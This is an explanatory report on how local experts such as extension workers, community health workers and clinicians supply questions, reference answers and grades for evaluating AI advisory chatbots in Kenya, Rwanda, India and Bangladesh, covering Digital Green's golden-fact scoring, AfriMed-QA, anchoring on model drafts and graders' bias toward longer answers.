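# Using Local Experts to Judge AI Advice in Underrepresented Settings

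## Who local experts are and why evaluations need them

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now advise farmers, patients and frontline health workers in many low- and middle-income countries. Farmer.Chat, a farming chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green, has handled more than 1.5 million queries in four countries, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026). *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. On some, a farmer with a basic phone can call, ask a question in Swahili or Hindi and hear an answer a few seconds later.

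Whoever runs or pays for such a service needs to know whether its answers are good. The best-known tests of language models help little because they concentrate on English and on subjects such as programming, mathematics and law. Rural Kenya and Bihar are underrepresented settings, meaning they rarely appear in the text used to train models or in the tests developers use to check them.

One remedy is to ask local experts, meaning people who give advice professionally in the setting under study, from village health workers to hospital doctors. They know things that test designers abroad don't. They also make mistakes, and much of the difficulty is in deciding how far to treat their judgement as the truth.

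### The people who give advice now

An extension worker is a government, NGO or company employee who advises farmers in person. Mbinya's (2022) doctoral thesis on the daily work of Kenyan extension staff, *Resourceful, creative, and committed*, describes the public role broadly as helping farmers get technical knowledge and technologies through training and demonstrations. Kenya's county governments run the public extension service. Staff in each ward plan and supervise field activities, and specialists in crops, livestock and fisheries work at county level. The Kenya Agricultural and Livestock Research Organization (KALRO) develops recommendations from field trials and trains extension staff in them, using written material such as its *Kenya Common Dry Beans Extension Manual*.

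That training is patchy. According to the Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development's *Kenya Agricultural Sector Extension Policy* (2023), extension staff have no programmes to keep their skills up to date and too few kinds of specialised skills, and many are close to retirement and have not passed on what they know.

There are also very few of them. Collis and colleagues report less than one extension worker per 1,000 farmers in Kenya and one per 750 in India. The Kenyan figure comes from a 2012 government document, but the ministry acknowledged in 2023 that the ratio had not improved, although some counties had hired staff. The ministry aims to reach one per 600 by 2029. Ratios vary widely by county. Nakuru County has one worker per 1,143 farmers, according to the Nation's *How a new agricultural extension policy could transform farming in Nakuru*, and Murang'a County has one per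 7,950, according to AFAAS's *Strengthening AEAS Delivery in Muranga County* (2024).

A community health worker (CHW) is a person with short training who gives basic care and referrals in their own community. There is no standard CHW role. The World Health Organization's guideline, as summarised in WHO (2020), recommends that countries choose CHWs partly for their acceptance by the community, and fit the content and length of training to the role. PATH's *Designing Trust*, a global health non-profit's guide to building medical test sets, reports that community health extension workers in Nigeria sort patients by urgency, give preventive care and health education, and refer complex cases. Local clinicians are nurses and doctors, who rank above CHWs and have longer professional training. The division of work between CHWs and clinicians varies by country. In a Kenyan dispensary, for example,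 a nurse is expected to diagnose, prescribe and decide whom to refer.

People build AI advisers mainly because staff are scarce. The shortage also limits testing, because an extension worker who serves a thousand farmers has to take time away from them to grade a chatbot's answers.

### Why passing an exam is not enough

Exams come with an answer key, so researchers turned to them early. *GPT-4 as an Agronomist Assistant?* (2023) took its test questions from American exams for certified crop advisers and Indian exams for graduate courses in agriculture. MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, is a common choice in medicine. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe such tests as a useful early signal that reflects recall of facts more than usefulness in practice.

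An exam is a reasonable filter for human advisers because they learn the rest on the job. An agronomist posted to a new district soon finds out which seed the shops stock, which pesticides the regulator has approved and when the rains actually start. A model doesn't get this experience, so it has only what people have written down and put online, and there is little of that for most rural districts.

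The missing knowledge matters even in medicine. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024), a medical test built from African sources, gives several examples. The right age for a vaccine can depend on when health services can reach children. Skin lesions look different on dark skin. Cancer patients in many African settings reach a doctor much later than Western patients do, which changes what the doctor should do at the first visit. Treatment also depends on which drugs and diagnostic equipment are available. Asiedu (2025), in *AfriMed-QA*, adds drug names, screening recommendations and what people can afford to these examples.

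Language errors can ruin an answer before the system's knowledge of farming or medicine matters. In Bihar, Collis and colleagues found that speech software had transcribed a Hindi speaker's pronunciation of "mushroom" as a similar-sounding word for mosquitoes, so the system searched for advice on the wrong subject.

### Two questions taken apart

Collis and colleagues illustrate their systems with a bean farmer in Embu County, on the slopes of Mount Kenya, who asks in Swahili when to plant. Part of the answer is the same anywhere. Bean seed needs moist soil to germinate and more rain soon afterwards, so a farmer without irrigation should wait until the rainy season has properly begun rather than sow after a stray early shower.

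The rest depends on local conditions. Embu has two rainy seasons a year, and March to May is the bigger one. In its *Advisories for the March-April-May (MAM) 2024 Rainy Season* (2024), the Kenya Meteorological Department advised farmers in the county to sow into wet soil when the weekly forecast shows at least three days of rain totalling more than 20 mm. It advised those who prefer to sow into dry ground to do so in the first week of the predicted onset. The department also listed bean varieties by altitude, recommending Nyota in all three of the county's zones but Mwitemania only in the middle one.

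Even a single county, Embu, is too large an area for judging planting advice. In *Farmers cautioned against early planting*, Waititu reports that county officials expected the long rains to reach the lower, drier parts of the county a week after the upper parts, and asked farmers not to plant on the showers then falling. The Embu Meteorological Office's *Embu Weekly Weather Forecast Valid 17th to 23rd March 2026* (2026) predicted moderate to heavy rain in places in the upper sub-counties and none in Kiambere ward. Advice to plant immediately could have been sound in the upper sub-counties but wasted seed in Kiambere. In October 2021, most farmers in the lower sub-counties planted on the first rains, which proved to be a false start, and their crops ran short of water, according to the Government of Kenya's drought bulletin *Embu (Mbeere) County* (2021).

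The answer also changes from year to year. For the short rains of 2024, the Kenya Meteorological Department's *Embu County Weather Outlook for the October-November-December (OND) 2024 Season* (2024) forecast that rain would start in the second half of October and stop in the first half of December, a season of roughly four to eight weeks. The Kenya Meteorological Service Authority's *Outlook for the October-November-December 2026 "Short Rains" Season* (2026) forecasts that rain will start about a week earlier and continue into January, a season of at least ten weeks. A slow-maturing variety is risky in the 2024 season but sensible in the 2026 one. The authority drew that conclusion for maize.

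Now suppose a CHW in the same county asks, during the 2026 rains, what to do about a two-year-old who has had watery diarrhoea since yesterday. Every manual gives the general advice to provide oral rehydration solution, keep feeding the child, and refer at once if the child is unusually drowsy or cannot drink. But the CHW also needs to know whether there is cholera in the district, whether the rehydration salts are in the kit or the family must buy them, and which clinic is open and reachable. The Kenya Meteorological Service Authority named cholera among the health risks of these rains and warned that floods could cut off health facilities. A reply that recommends a stool culture might do well in an exam, but the CHW cannot use it if the nearest laboratory is across a flooded road.

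In both cases, a competent agronomist or doctor in another country could check the general part. Checking the local part requires someone who works where the advice will be used, or a current document from that place. The two parts are often hard to separate. For example, a cholera outbreak changes how readily a community health worker should refer a child who would stay home under the general rule.

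### What counts as the right answer

Ground truth, also called the reference standard, is the answer or verdict that an evaluation treats as correct when it scores a model. McKinney and colleagues point out that its rigour varies widely, from codes already in patients' records to the consensus of an expert panel. For advice in underrepresented settings, the main sources of ground truth are written guidelines, expert judgement and measured outcomes.

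Written guidelines include treatment protocols, extension manuals and seasonal advisories like the ones for Embu. People can use them to settle questions that an official body has already decided, such as a drug dose or the 20 mm rule. But most of what farmers and patients ask is too specific for any guideline to cover. Guidelines also go out of date. An answer key built on the 2024 short-rains dates would mark a correct 2026 answer wrong. They can be hard to find, too. The Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development describes Kenya's agricultural knowledge as fragmented, with many public and private bodies collecting it separately and nobody reconciling the results.

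A local expert such as an extension worker can tell whether a farmer could afford the recommended fertiliser or would understand the advice. Collis and colleagues found it difficult to write non-trivial farming questions with one correct answer regardless of context, because so much depends on the previous crop, the fertiliser already in the soil and the inputs the farmer can get. For their 114-question test, they therefore had agronomists grade the models' answers on five criteria, including factual correctness and actionability, and treated those grades as the ground truth. The agronomists rated all the models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. The models may have been equally good, or the agronomists may have been unable to see the differences, and the grades alone are not enough to determine which. Experts also cannot answer a question when nobody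 in the district has the necessary evidence, or notice an error that all their colleagues share.

Measured outcomes, such as harvests and recoveries, come closest to what everyone cares about, but they are slow to appear and strongly affected by chance. A farmer may ignore the warnings, plant on the first shower and get lucky, or follow perfect advice and lose the crop to a dry November, so one result is very little evidence about the quality of one answer. Averaging out the luck requires many farms and a comparison group, and such a study evaluates the whole service rather than any one reply. Outcomes also depend on what people do with the advice. In a survey of more than 800 farmers who used the five services, half of those who had not applied the information blamed missing inputs or lack of money. Collis and colleagues treat rigorous studies of the effect on yields as the next step.

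Most evaluations rely on experts because guidelines cover too little and outcomes are known too late. This seems reasonable for questions of fit and feasibility. It is weaker where a current guideline or field trial already answers the question, and in those cases the guideline or trial should take precedence over the expert's judgment.

### Three jobs for an expert

Experts can supply questions, supply reference answers, or score the model's answers directly. A reference answer is one that an expert has written or corrected, and evaluators compare the model's answer with it.

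PATH and its partners gave these jobs to different people. In Kenya, 145 nurses from primary care facilities in five counties submitted scenarios from their own patient encounters, and 51 clinicians serving the same regions answered 5,107 of them. Three panels of two experts then graded 500 of the models' responses. In Nigeria, 283 community health extension workers sent in questions, some with photographs of rashes or recordings of patients, and 66 general practitioners answered them. A Rwandan project divided the work similarly between community health workers and clinicians.

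The division makes sense because the jobs call for different knowledge. A health worker who sends in a question about a rash does not need to know the answer, and questions that frontline workers can't answer are the kind worth collecting. The worker contributes the case as it appeared, in the words that people there use. The doctor who writes the reference answer knows more medicine but may not know what a clinic three hours away has in stock. A grader needs some medical knowledge and some knowledge of local conditions.

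The agronomists who worked with Collis and colleagues picked questions, wrote reference answers and graded the models. Having the same people do all three jobs is cheaper and keeps the standard consistent, but it also removes a check. A mistaken belief about fertiliser timing, for example, can enter the reference answer and go unnoticed if the grader shares it.

### AfriMed-QA and the limits of exam questions

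AfriMed-QA was an early and large attempt to build a medical test from African sources. Olatunji and colleagues gathered 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors, who came from more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries. About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, about 1,200 ask for a short written answer, and 10,000 are questions a patient might ask. The organisers told the clinicians to use only African sources and to leave out American exam-preparation questions. No contributor could submit more than 300 questions. Coverage is still uneven, as Asiedu acknowledges, with more than half of the expert multiple-choice questions coming from Nigeria.

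The best of the 30 models, GPT-4o, got 79% of the expert multiple-choice questions right, almost nine percentage points below its score on MedQA. Models have improved a lot since then, so that gap is out of date, but two other results are still useful. First, the models did relatively well on questions that mentioned an African city or country, which Olatunji and colleagues found counter-intuitive and said needed further study. A likely explanation is that a question can mention a place without requiring local knowledge. For example, a question about a patient "with recent travel to Uganda" may need only textbook knowledge. Second, on the patient-style questions, raters who did not know the source of the answers scored the leading models' answers above those of clinicians, which more often left out relevant information. This means that an answer written by a local clinician is not necessarily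 a good reference answer.

One published sample question describes a woman with worsening muscle weakness, gives her creatine kinase and HIV test results, and offers four diagnoses. This format leaves out the work of examining the patient, ordering the right tests and discarding irrelevant information. A CHW has no creatine kinase result or list of four options, and usually has to decide whether to treat, wait or send the patient on a long and expensive journey.

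The patient-style questions in AfriMed-QA are not multiple-choice, but the organisers chose their subjects in advance. To protect privacy and avoid repetition, they gave contributors imagined situations drawn from a list of 472 conditions, symptoms and complaints common in African communities, and asked what they would want to know. How often a condition appears in the test therefore may not match how often people experience it.

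## Gathering questions and reference answers

Some teams collect questions that people have already asked, usually from a chatbot's logs, whereas AfriMed-QA had contributors imagine them. The choice affects what a test measures, because people with a real problem ask questions differently from contributors who have to invent a problem.

### Real questions and invented ones

In *KrishokChat*, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) used both methods in Bangladesh. They generated most of their test, 85,979 Bengali items, mainly from government publications. They also collected 1,000 real queries. For 300 of these, they interviewed smallholders in two districts and asked each for the question they would otherwise take to an extension officer. The other 700 came from Facebook groups and a question-and-answer website.

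The farmers' queries were short, colloquial and often incomplete. A farmer may leave out the crop or describe a symptom that fits many diseases. Training a model on the generated items greatly improved its answers to other generated questions about general farming knowledge, but Reza and colleagues describe the problem of transferring this improvement to farmers' own language as largely unsolved. A good score on tidy, generated questions is therefore weak evidence that a service can answer its callers' questions.

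Vague queries also make it harder to decide what the right answer is. Searching a whole library of manuals for "yellow leaves" tends to return a fluent passage about the wrong crop. Reza and colleagues used the crop, symptom and category to narrow 2,946 passages to a handful, then one of the researchers chose the passage that best answered the farmer. A practising extension officer checked 69 of these choices, but the other reference answers depend on a researcher's interpretation of what the farmer meant.

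Sometimes the best reply is a clarifying question. *KrishokChat* includes 16,896 items whose reference answer asks for the most useful missing detail. MIRAGE, a test built from real conversations between users and agricultural experts, also covers the choice between answering and asking for clarification, according to CropWizard's *Benchmarking Research and AI AgriBench*.

Invented questions have their own problems. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had 15 paid workers in India write health questions for a test called Samiksha. The examples the organisers gave them influenced what they wrote. One about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites, and one about avoiding mango and jackfruit in pregnancy may have prompted a question about papaya leaves. Their questions also tended to be less urgent than the ones people ask in practice.

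Hamna and colleagues also had real queries from the logs of a working health chatbot. They chose 260 and had workers translate them into three languages, but left them all out of the evaluation. Many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone. For example, "Tell me about implants" could refer to contraception or to teeth. Keeping the earlier messages would solve this but give users somewhat less privacy.

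A mixture of methods seems best. Precision Development, a non-profit that works on digital advice for farmers, suggests that a language model can generate questions on fact-based subjects, such as the rules of a government scheme, but wants experts to curate the questions and answers for agronomy. It recommends adding real queries in both cases.

### Common questions, rare questions and missing people

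Even a large query log is repetitive. In the farmer queries that Digital Green collected, about 20% of query types made up 70% of the volume. A random sample of such a log represents common questions well but contains few rare ones, and some of the most dangerous questions are rare. Suppose one query in 2,000 concerns a particular pesticide poisoning. A random sample of 1,000 queries will probably contain none of these, yet a service that has handled 1.5 million queries will have received about 750.

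Evaluators can address this by including more of the rare and risky types and then weighting the results by each type's share of traffic. If a model scores 90% on common questions, which make up 70% of traffic, and 60% on the rest, its weighted score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81%. Without the weights, a test with equal numbers of each would give 75%. Publishing the 60% separately also makes sense, since a good average can hide it.

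Logs also leave out everyone who does not use the service. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, sorted the chatbot's 8,805 Kenyan users into extension agents, ordinary farmers, agricultural entrepreneurs and "lead farmers", who each pass advice on to 15 to 30 others. An extension agent who types in a neighbour's problem has already rephrased it as an agronomist would. In Collis and colleagues' survey of farmers who used the five services in Kenya and Bihar, only 38% were women, and 30% had a university, polytechnic or similar qualification, a higher share than among smallholders generally. Speech and translation software also worked poorly for languages such as Gikuyu and Bhojpuri, so people who speak only those languages leave few usable queries.

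A test drawn from these logs has the same gaps, so a model can do well on it while failing the people who most need advice. In *Beyond the model*, Kpodo and colleagues recommend measuring who benefits and who is left out rather than assuming a service is fair. Field interviews like the ones in Bangladesh can reach some of the people missing from the logs, but they may miss sensitive questions. Indian health organisations told Hamna and colleagues that users, particularly women, may ask a chatbot sensitive questions they would not raise with their families. They may not raise them with an interviewer either.

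### From a farmer's query to a list of facts

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* describes in unusual detail how Digital Green turned queries from Bihar into questions with reference answers. Software converted each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped queries with similar embeddings into clusters. Digital Green prioritized the large clusters for expert review, along with unusual or ambiguous topics, low-confidence model answers, and items that reviewers had flagged before.

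The reviewers started from an answer written by a language model, which they scored from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance to the local context. They marked the passages that were wrong or incomplete and then wrote a corrected version, often adding local details such as a pesticide formulation approved in the area, planting dates for Bihar or nutrient advice for the soil. The corrected version became the reference answer, which Digital Green calls a Golden Answer. The Bihar collection has 11,966 of them, covering 60 crops.

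Digital Green did similar work in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. It found some evidence that core principles such as nutrient ratios apply across countries, but that guidance on pests, approved pesticides and cropping calendars needs experts from each region.

A reference answer is awkward to score against because two good answers can use entirely different words. Collis and colleagues tried measures that count shared words and phrases, and expected low values for this reason. Digital Green instead split each reference answer into golden facts, each one a single recommendation with the dose, timing or method needed to act on it. A language model did the splitting in three steps:

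1. It merged recommendations that differed only in wording, which shortened the list by about 15%.
2. It looked for conflicts, such as two different doses for the same job, and sent serious ones back to an expert.
3. It wrote out each remaining recommendation as a short statement that makes sense alone.

Splitting the answers produced 110,723 golden facts, about nine per answer. The experts approved the answers rather than each fact, so a splitting mistake could enter the answer key without an expert seeing it.

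To check the reviewers' work, Digital Green had two people independently score 20% of the items, chosen to cover a range of crops and query types. If their scores differed by more than one point on any of the five criteria, a senior agronomist decided the score. Another 10% of the queue consisted of control items, which are answers that the reviewers had already scored. A reviewer who gave an answer 4 in March and 2 in June has changed standards, and double scoring alone might not reveal this if a colleague drifted in the same direction.

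Some questions have several good answers, so when an organic and a chemical treatment would both work, reviewers recorded both. Otherwise, a model could unfairly lose marks for suggesting neem oil because the reviewer preferred a synthetic insecticide. Reviewers also flagged and excluded responses that recommended banned pesticides, left out required safety instructions or contained gender-insensitive content.

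### Scoring an answer against the list

Digital Green's scoring method, DG-EVAL, splits the model's answer into facts as well, and a language model compares the two lists. It matches by meaning, so "three weeks after transplanting" counts as "21 days after transplanting". "Apply urea after transplanting" does not match a golden fact that gives a dose and a date. The main scores are:

- **Recall** = golden facts found in the model's answer ÷ all golden facts
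- **Precision** = facts in the model's answer that match a golden fact ÷ all facts in the model's answer
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall measures how complete an answer is, and precision measures how much of it the answer key supports. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. In Digital Green's tests, for example, the small model Llama 3 8B had a precision of 94.2% because it gave very few facts, but its recall was 13.4% and its F1 only 23.5%.

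Digital Green illustrates the splitting with a recommendation for fertilising rice with urea, a common source of nitrogen. The reference answer gives five golden facts:

1. Apply 120 kg of urea per hectare.
2. Split it into two doses.
3. Apply the first dose 21 days after transplanting.
4. Apply the second dose 45 days after transplanting.
5. Make sure the soil is moist beforehand.

Suppose a model outputs advice to the farmer to apply 120 kg per hectare in two doses, to give the first after three weeks, and not to spread urea just before heavy rain. This advice contains four facts, and three match the list. Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or about 67%.

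The warning about rain is sensible because heavy rain can wash the fertiliser away. It still lowers the model's precision as much as a false statement would, because the reviewer did not think to include it.

The three scores also ignore how harmful an error is. If the model had recommended 1,200 kg instead of 120 kg, it would have lost one match, the same as if it had replaced the dose with a harmless tip. DG-EVAL therefore has a separate check for contradictions, which looks for conflicts in numbers, in instructions to do or avoid something, and in methods. It would catch an answer recommending 5 ml of an insecticide per litre of water where the golden fact says 0.5 ml. On 200 pesticide questions, Digital Green counted about six contradictions from the ordinary models and about three from its improved system, which are too few to establish much.

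### What the scores showed

Digital Green fine-tuned several models by training them further on 9,572 of the queries and their golden facts. It kept 1,197 queries aside for testing. The table below shows the results for GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The last row comes from FActScore, an older method that splits an answer into facts and checks each one against Wikipedia.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
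|---|---|---|
| Recall | 26.2% | 50.3% |
| Precision | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| F1 | 37.2% | 51.8% |
| FActScore | 0.72 | 0.68 |

These results are for older models, and current ones would probably start higher. The disagreement between the two methods will stay relevant for longer. Recall measured against the local experts' list nearly doubled, while the Wikipedia-based score fell slightly.

Digital Green's paper suggests that Wikipedia lacks specialised agricultural knowledge, which is surely true of locally approved pesticides in Bihar. It also acknowledges that the fine-tuned model may make claims that are harder to verify from general sources. A simpler explanation for much of the disagreement is that FActScore measures only precision, which also fell when measured against Digital Green's own list, while all the improvement was in recall. The comparison is therefore good evidence that evaluators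 need a local list to check whether an answer is complete, but much weaker evidence that Wikipedia misjudges individual facts.

The original model's recall of 26% may understate its knowledge, because it may have left out facts to give a shorter answer. Digital Green found that fine-tuned models listed more facts even on subjects where the original model had demonstrated knowledge, so some of the gain comes from learning to write fuller answers. Farmers might still prefer fuller answers. Four agronomists compared 308 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which, and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 66% of the time.

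The fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini did best on irrigation, with an average F1 of 61.1%, and worst on when to harvest, with 44.6%. Digital Green attributes the high score to irrigation's standard recommendations, which give definite times and quantities. The right harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market. A fixed list of facts can't easily account for these, so the low harvest score may be due as much to the answer key as to the model.

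### How far to trust the answer key

The review team had only four people, each with five to ten years' experience. If they shared the 11,966 answers equally, each corrected about 3,000, not counting any double scoring. None of Digital Green's checks would catch a mistake that all four share. The training data and the test both came from this team's answers, so a fine-tuned model gets credit for learning what these reviewers like to mention, whether or not other agronomists in Bihar would mention it. Having a few outsiders write reference answers for part of the test would show how much this matters.

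Starting from a model's draft creates another problem, called anchoring, in which people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this with 410 online workers who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they generally felt more confident. They adopted many of the suggestions, and using the resulting labels as ground truth significantly raised the models' measured performance, because the labels were partly model-generated.

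A model's suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels were on average 43.9% similar to the model's when the experts worked alone and 71.5% similar when they saw its suggestions.

Both experiments involved sorting text by theme, which leaves more room for interpretation than checking a urea dose. An agronomist who knows the correct dose will probably change a wrong one. Omissions are a bigger worry, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. If the draft doesn't mention moist soil and the reviewer doesn't add it, the fact never gets onto the list, and models lose no marks for leaving it out.

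In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classifies texts by attributes of the speaker, annotators made their own first judgement before seeing the model's output. An agronomist could write down the main points of an answer before opening the draft. This takes longer, but an evaluator could do it for a few hundred items and check whether the lists differ. The drafts are still worth keeping, since the model in *WhoSaidIt* sometimes found examples that people had overlooked.

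The problem of correct facts missing from the list is easier to reduce. An expert can sort a sample of the unmatched facts into right, wrong and irrelevant. Until someone does this, a precision of 53.3% does not show that 46.7% of the model's facts were false. Golden facts can also go out of date. Digital Green notes that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years, so a model scored against an old list may get credit for advice that is no longer legal or effective.

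### Other ways to build a test

Samiksha has no reference answers. Hamna and colleagues began by interviewing five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, most of which had already deployed chatbots. They had planned to ask for model questions and answers, but the organisations had time for only a few hour-long sessions. The researchers switched to open conversations and drew eight themes from them, including maternal health, chronic conditions and care for older people. The 15 workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions on these themes and a catch-all category.

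The resulting questions are more like real life than most medical test questions. One woman had her first child by Caesarean section, is under pressure to have another and wants to know whether she can give birth normally this time. Another person runs a household where everyone from the children to the grandparents needs different food. Hamna and colleagues argue that questions like these have no single correct answer, and that writing one would bring back the institutional bias they wanted to avoid. Good reference answers would also have taken a lot of expert time. Instead, native speakers rated the models' replies using criteria based on the organisations' advice.

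This argument works well for the household meals but is less convincing for other questions in the set. A doctor could write a reference answer for the person with dengue who asks whether papaya leaves will help, or for the person who has heard that wearing jeans at night makes women less fertile. The raters themselves said that accuracy was hard to judge, and Hamna and colleagues concluded that experts need a separate set of criteria for accuracy and safety. The question writers were also a narrow group. They were between 19 and 36 years old, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They could write about an elderly father's diet, but no elderly people wrote questions themselves.

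AIEP, the initiative behind the five services in Kenya and Bihar, used experts more heavily. Some of its 114 questions came from common themes among 28,896 user questions. Agronomists wrote the reference answers themselves, which gives some protection against anchoring. Collis and colleagues also produced a multiple-choice version with the agronomists' help, which they found much easier to mark but less representative of what farmers ask.

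When experts are scarce and work carefully, the test tends to be small. If graders marked each answer right or wrong, a model that scored 90% on 114 questions would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points. On Digital Green's 1,197 test queries, the margin would be less than two points. The small number of questions may partly explain why the agronomists' ratings in the AIEP study did not distinguish between the models. Digital Green, which also contributed to the initiative, had 5,000 vetted question-answer pairs for Bihar by April 2025. It estimates that even a baseline for the main crops and languages needs 10,000 to 20,000 pairs.

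Collis and colleagues kept the 114 questions private because developers might otherwise train on them, deliberately or not. Digital Green published its question-and-answer collection, so other researchers can check and reuse it, but a later model could score well because it has memorized the answers.

AI AgriBench drew its questions from documents instead of people. The University of Illinois leads the project, whose members include Bayer, John Deere, Microsoft and Digital Green. GPT-4o Mini wrote 84,385 questions and answers from American extension publications and similar material. Software removed duplicates, unsuitable questions and answers that the source did not support. Experts then reviewed 951 of the remaining pairs and kept 416. According to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*, these experts were volunteers, and the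 organisers keep the final questions and answers confidential.

Several models score above 95% for accuracy on this test, so it can no longer distinguish the best ones. The scores suggest that models have learned general agronomy well, but they have little bearing on a farm in Embu or Bihar. The instructions to GPT-4o Mini ruled out references to particular regions, and the current version of the test does not cover choices of seed or products, or decisions that depend on a farm's own data. The 95% also cannot be compared directly with the 26% recall in Bihar, because AI AgriBench grades overall accuracy rather than counting how many facts from a list the model mentioned.

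The selection of the 416 pairs probably made the test easier too. AI AgriBench kept pairs that received only "good" ratings and dropped 85 that one reviewer rated good and another rated not good. Some of those were no doubt badly written, but others may have been questions on which experienced farmers and advisers disagree because the answer depends on where they work.

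## Asking experts to grade a model's answers

A test without reference answers, such as Samiksha, depends on graders to judge each answer. Tests with reference answers often need graders too, because an answer can match the reference and still be useless, such as a correct urea dose for a farmer who can't afford urea. A grader can rate an answer from 1 to 5, check it against a list of criteria, choose the better of two answers, mark the mistakes, or estimate how much harm the answer would do. Different methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

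### The Rwandan comparison

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used ratings to compare five language models with doctors and nurses in Rwanda. The study started with 101 community health workers from four districts. After a one-day workshop, they spent three weeks recording questions on a phone app in Kinyarwanda, the national language. The organisers had taught them to describe the patient, the relevant history, their own assessment and what they had done so far before asking their question.

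Six nurses reviewed the 7,143 recordings. They rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, didn't follow this structure or lacked information a clinician would need, which left 5,609 questions. Malaria was the most common named subject, with 1,133 questions.

Fourteen general practitioners (GPs) and six senior nurses answered 5,422 of the questions, or about 270 each. Their answers stood in for the advice a CHW might get from a remote service. Five models answered the same questions: Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, an open-source medical model.

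Six senior doctors then graded the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. They worked in two groups, each with two evaluators and a supervisor. For every question, the evaluators separately scored one clinician's answer and the five models' answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria:

- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- knowledge
- reasoning
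- irrelevant content
- omissions
- severity of possible harm
- likelihood of harm
- clarity
- understanding of the local context
- demographic bias

Most of these came from Google's evaluation of its medical model Med-PaLM 2. Rutunda and colleagues added or adapted the last two after consulting local stakeholders.

Evaluators whose scores differed by more than one point met to discuss the difference. The researchers removed the 18 questions on which the evaluators could not resolve their disagreement, leaving 506.

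In English, Gemini 2 averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron 3.99. Every model outscored the clinicians on every criterion. Gemini's lead over the GPs averaged 0.83 points and ranged from 0.38 to 1.10 across criteria, so the GPs averaged about 3.7. The clinicians were also less consistent across subjects. The nurses averaged 4.08 on maternal and newborn health but 3.24 on family planning, while Gemini's averages stayed between 4.32 and 4.63.

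Meditron's Kinyarwanda output was unusable. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still scored higher than the clinicians.

All five models are now old, and current ones are much more capable. There seems to be no published test of newer models' answers to the Rwandan questions, although *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* used newer models to grade the old answers. The nearest later test is the Kenyan project that collected questions from nurses. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared Kenyan clinicians with five models that are also no longer current, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also used 11 criteria and a five-point scale, and they hid the source of each answer from the physicians who graded it.

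### What the doctors may have been rewarding

One published example shows how different the answers looked. During a commemoration of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi, a 52-year-old woman began speaking loudly. A CHW who thought she was traumatised took her somewhere quiet, then asked what else to do to help. The clinician answered in a single paragraph, suggesting that she might have post-traumatic stress disorder, perhaps with another disorder, and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini's answer was several hundred words long and divided by headings. It included a breathing exercise, advice to listen without pressing her for details, places to refer her, and a suggestion to check whether the woman, who weighed 38 kg, was getting enough food.

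Gemini's answer is more useful to someone sitting beside the woman, and a doctor could reasonably score it higher. But it is less local than it looks, because although it mentions the commemorations and the community courts that tried genocide suspects, it leaves the CHW to find out which mental health services are nearby. It also includes a question about what resources the CHW has, which went unanswered because the study allowed only one question and one answer.

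Rutunda and colleagues observed that the graders seemed to prefer the models' structured, comprehensive answers to the clinicians' shorter ones. Some of that preference is fair, because an answer that leaves out when to refer a patient should lose marks, and one of the GPs' lowest average scores was 3.38 for omissions. But the models also scored higher than the clinicians on avoiding irrelevant content, even though they wrote more. This may be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the score on every criterion.

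An experiment in *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much can be lost through brevity. Six physicians graded answers that doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 gave to 100 real patient questions. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time. The table shows the scores for correctness, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of answer | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
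|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The doctors went from last place to first. Their answers were the shortest on average, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders confused length with correctness. Grading single sentences has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalize an answer for leaving things out.

The effect also appears with newer models. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers from four AI systems. Each system won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may sometimes be more accurate, but that probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

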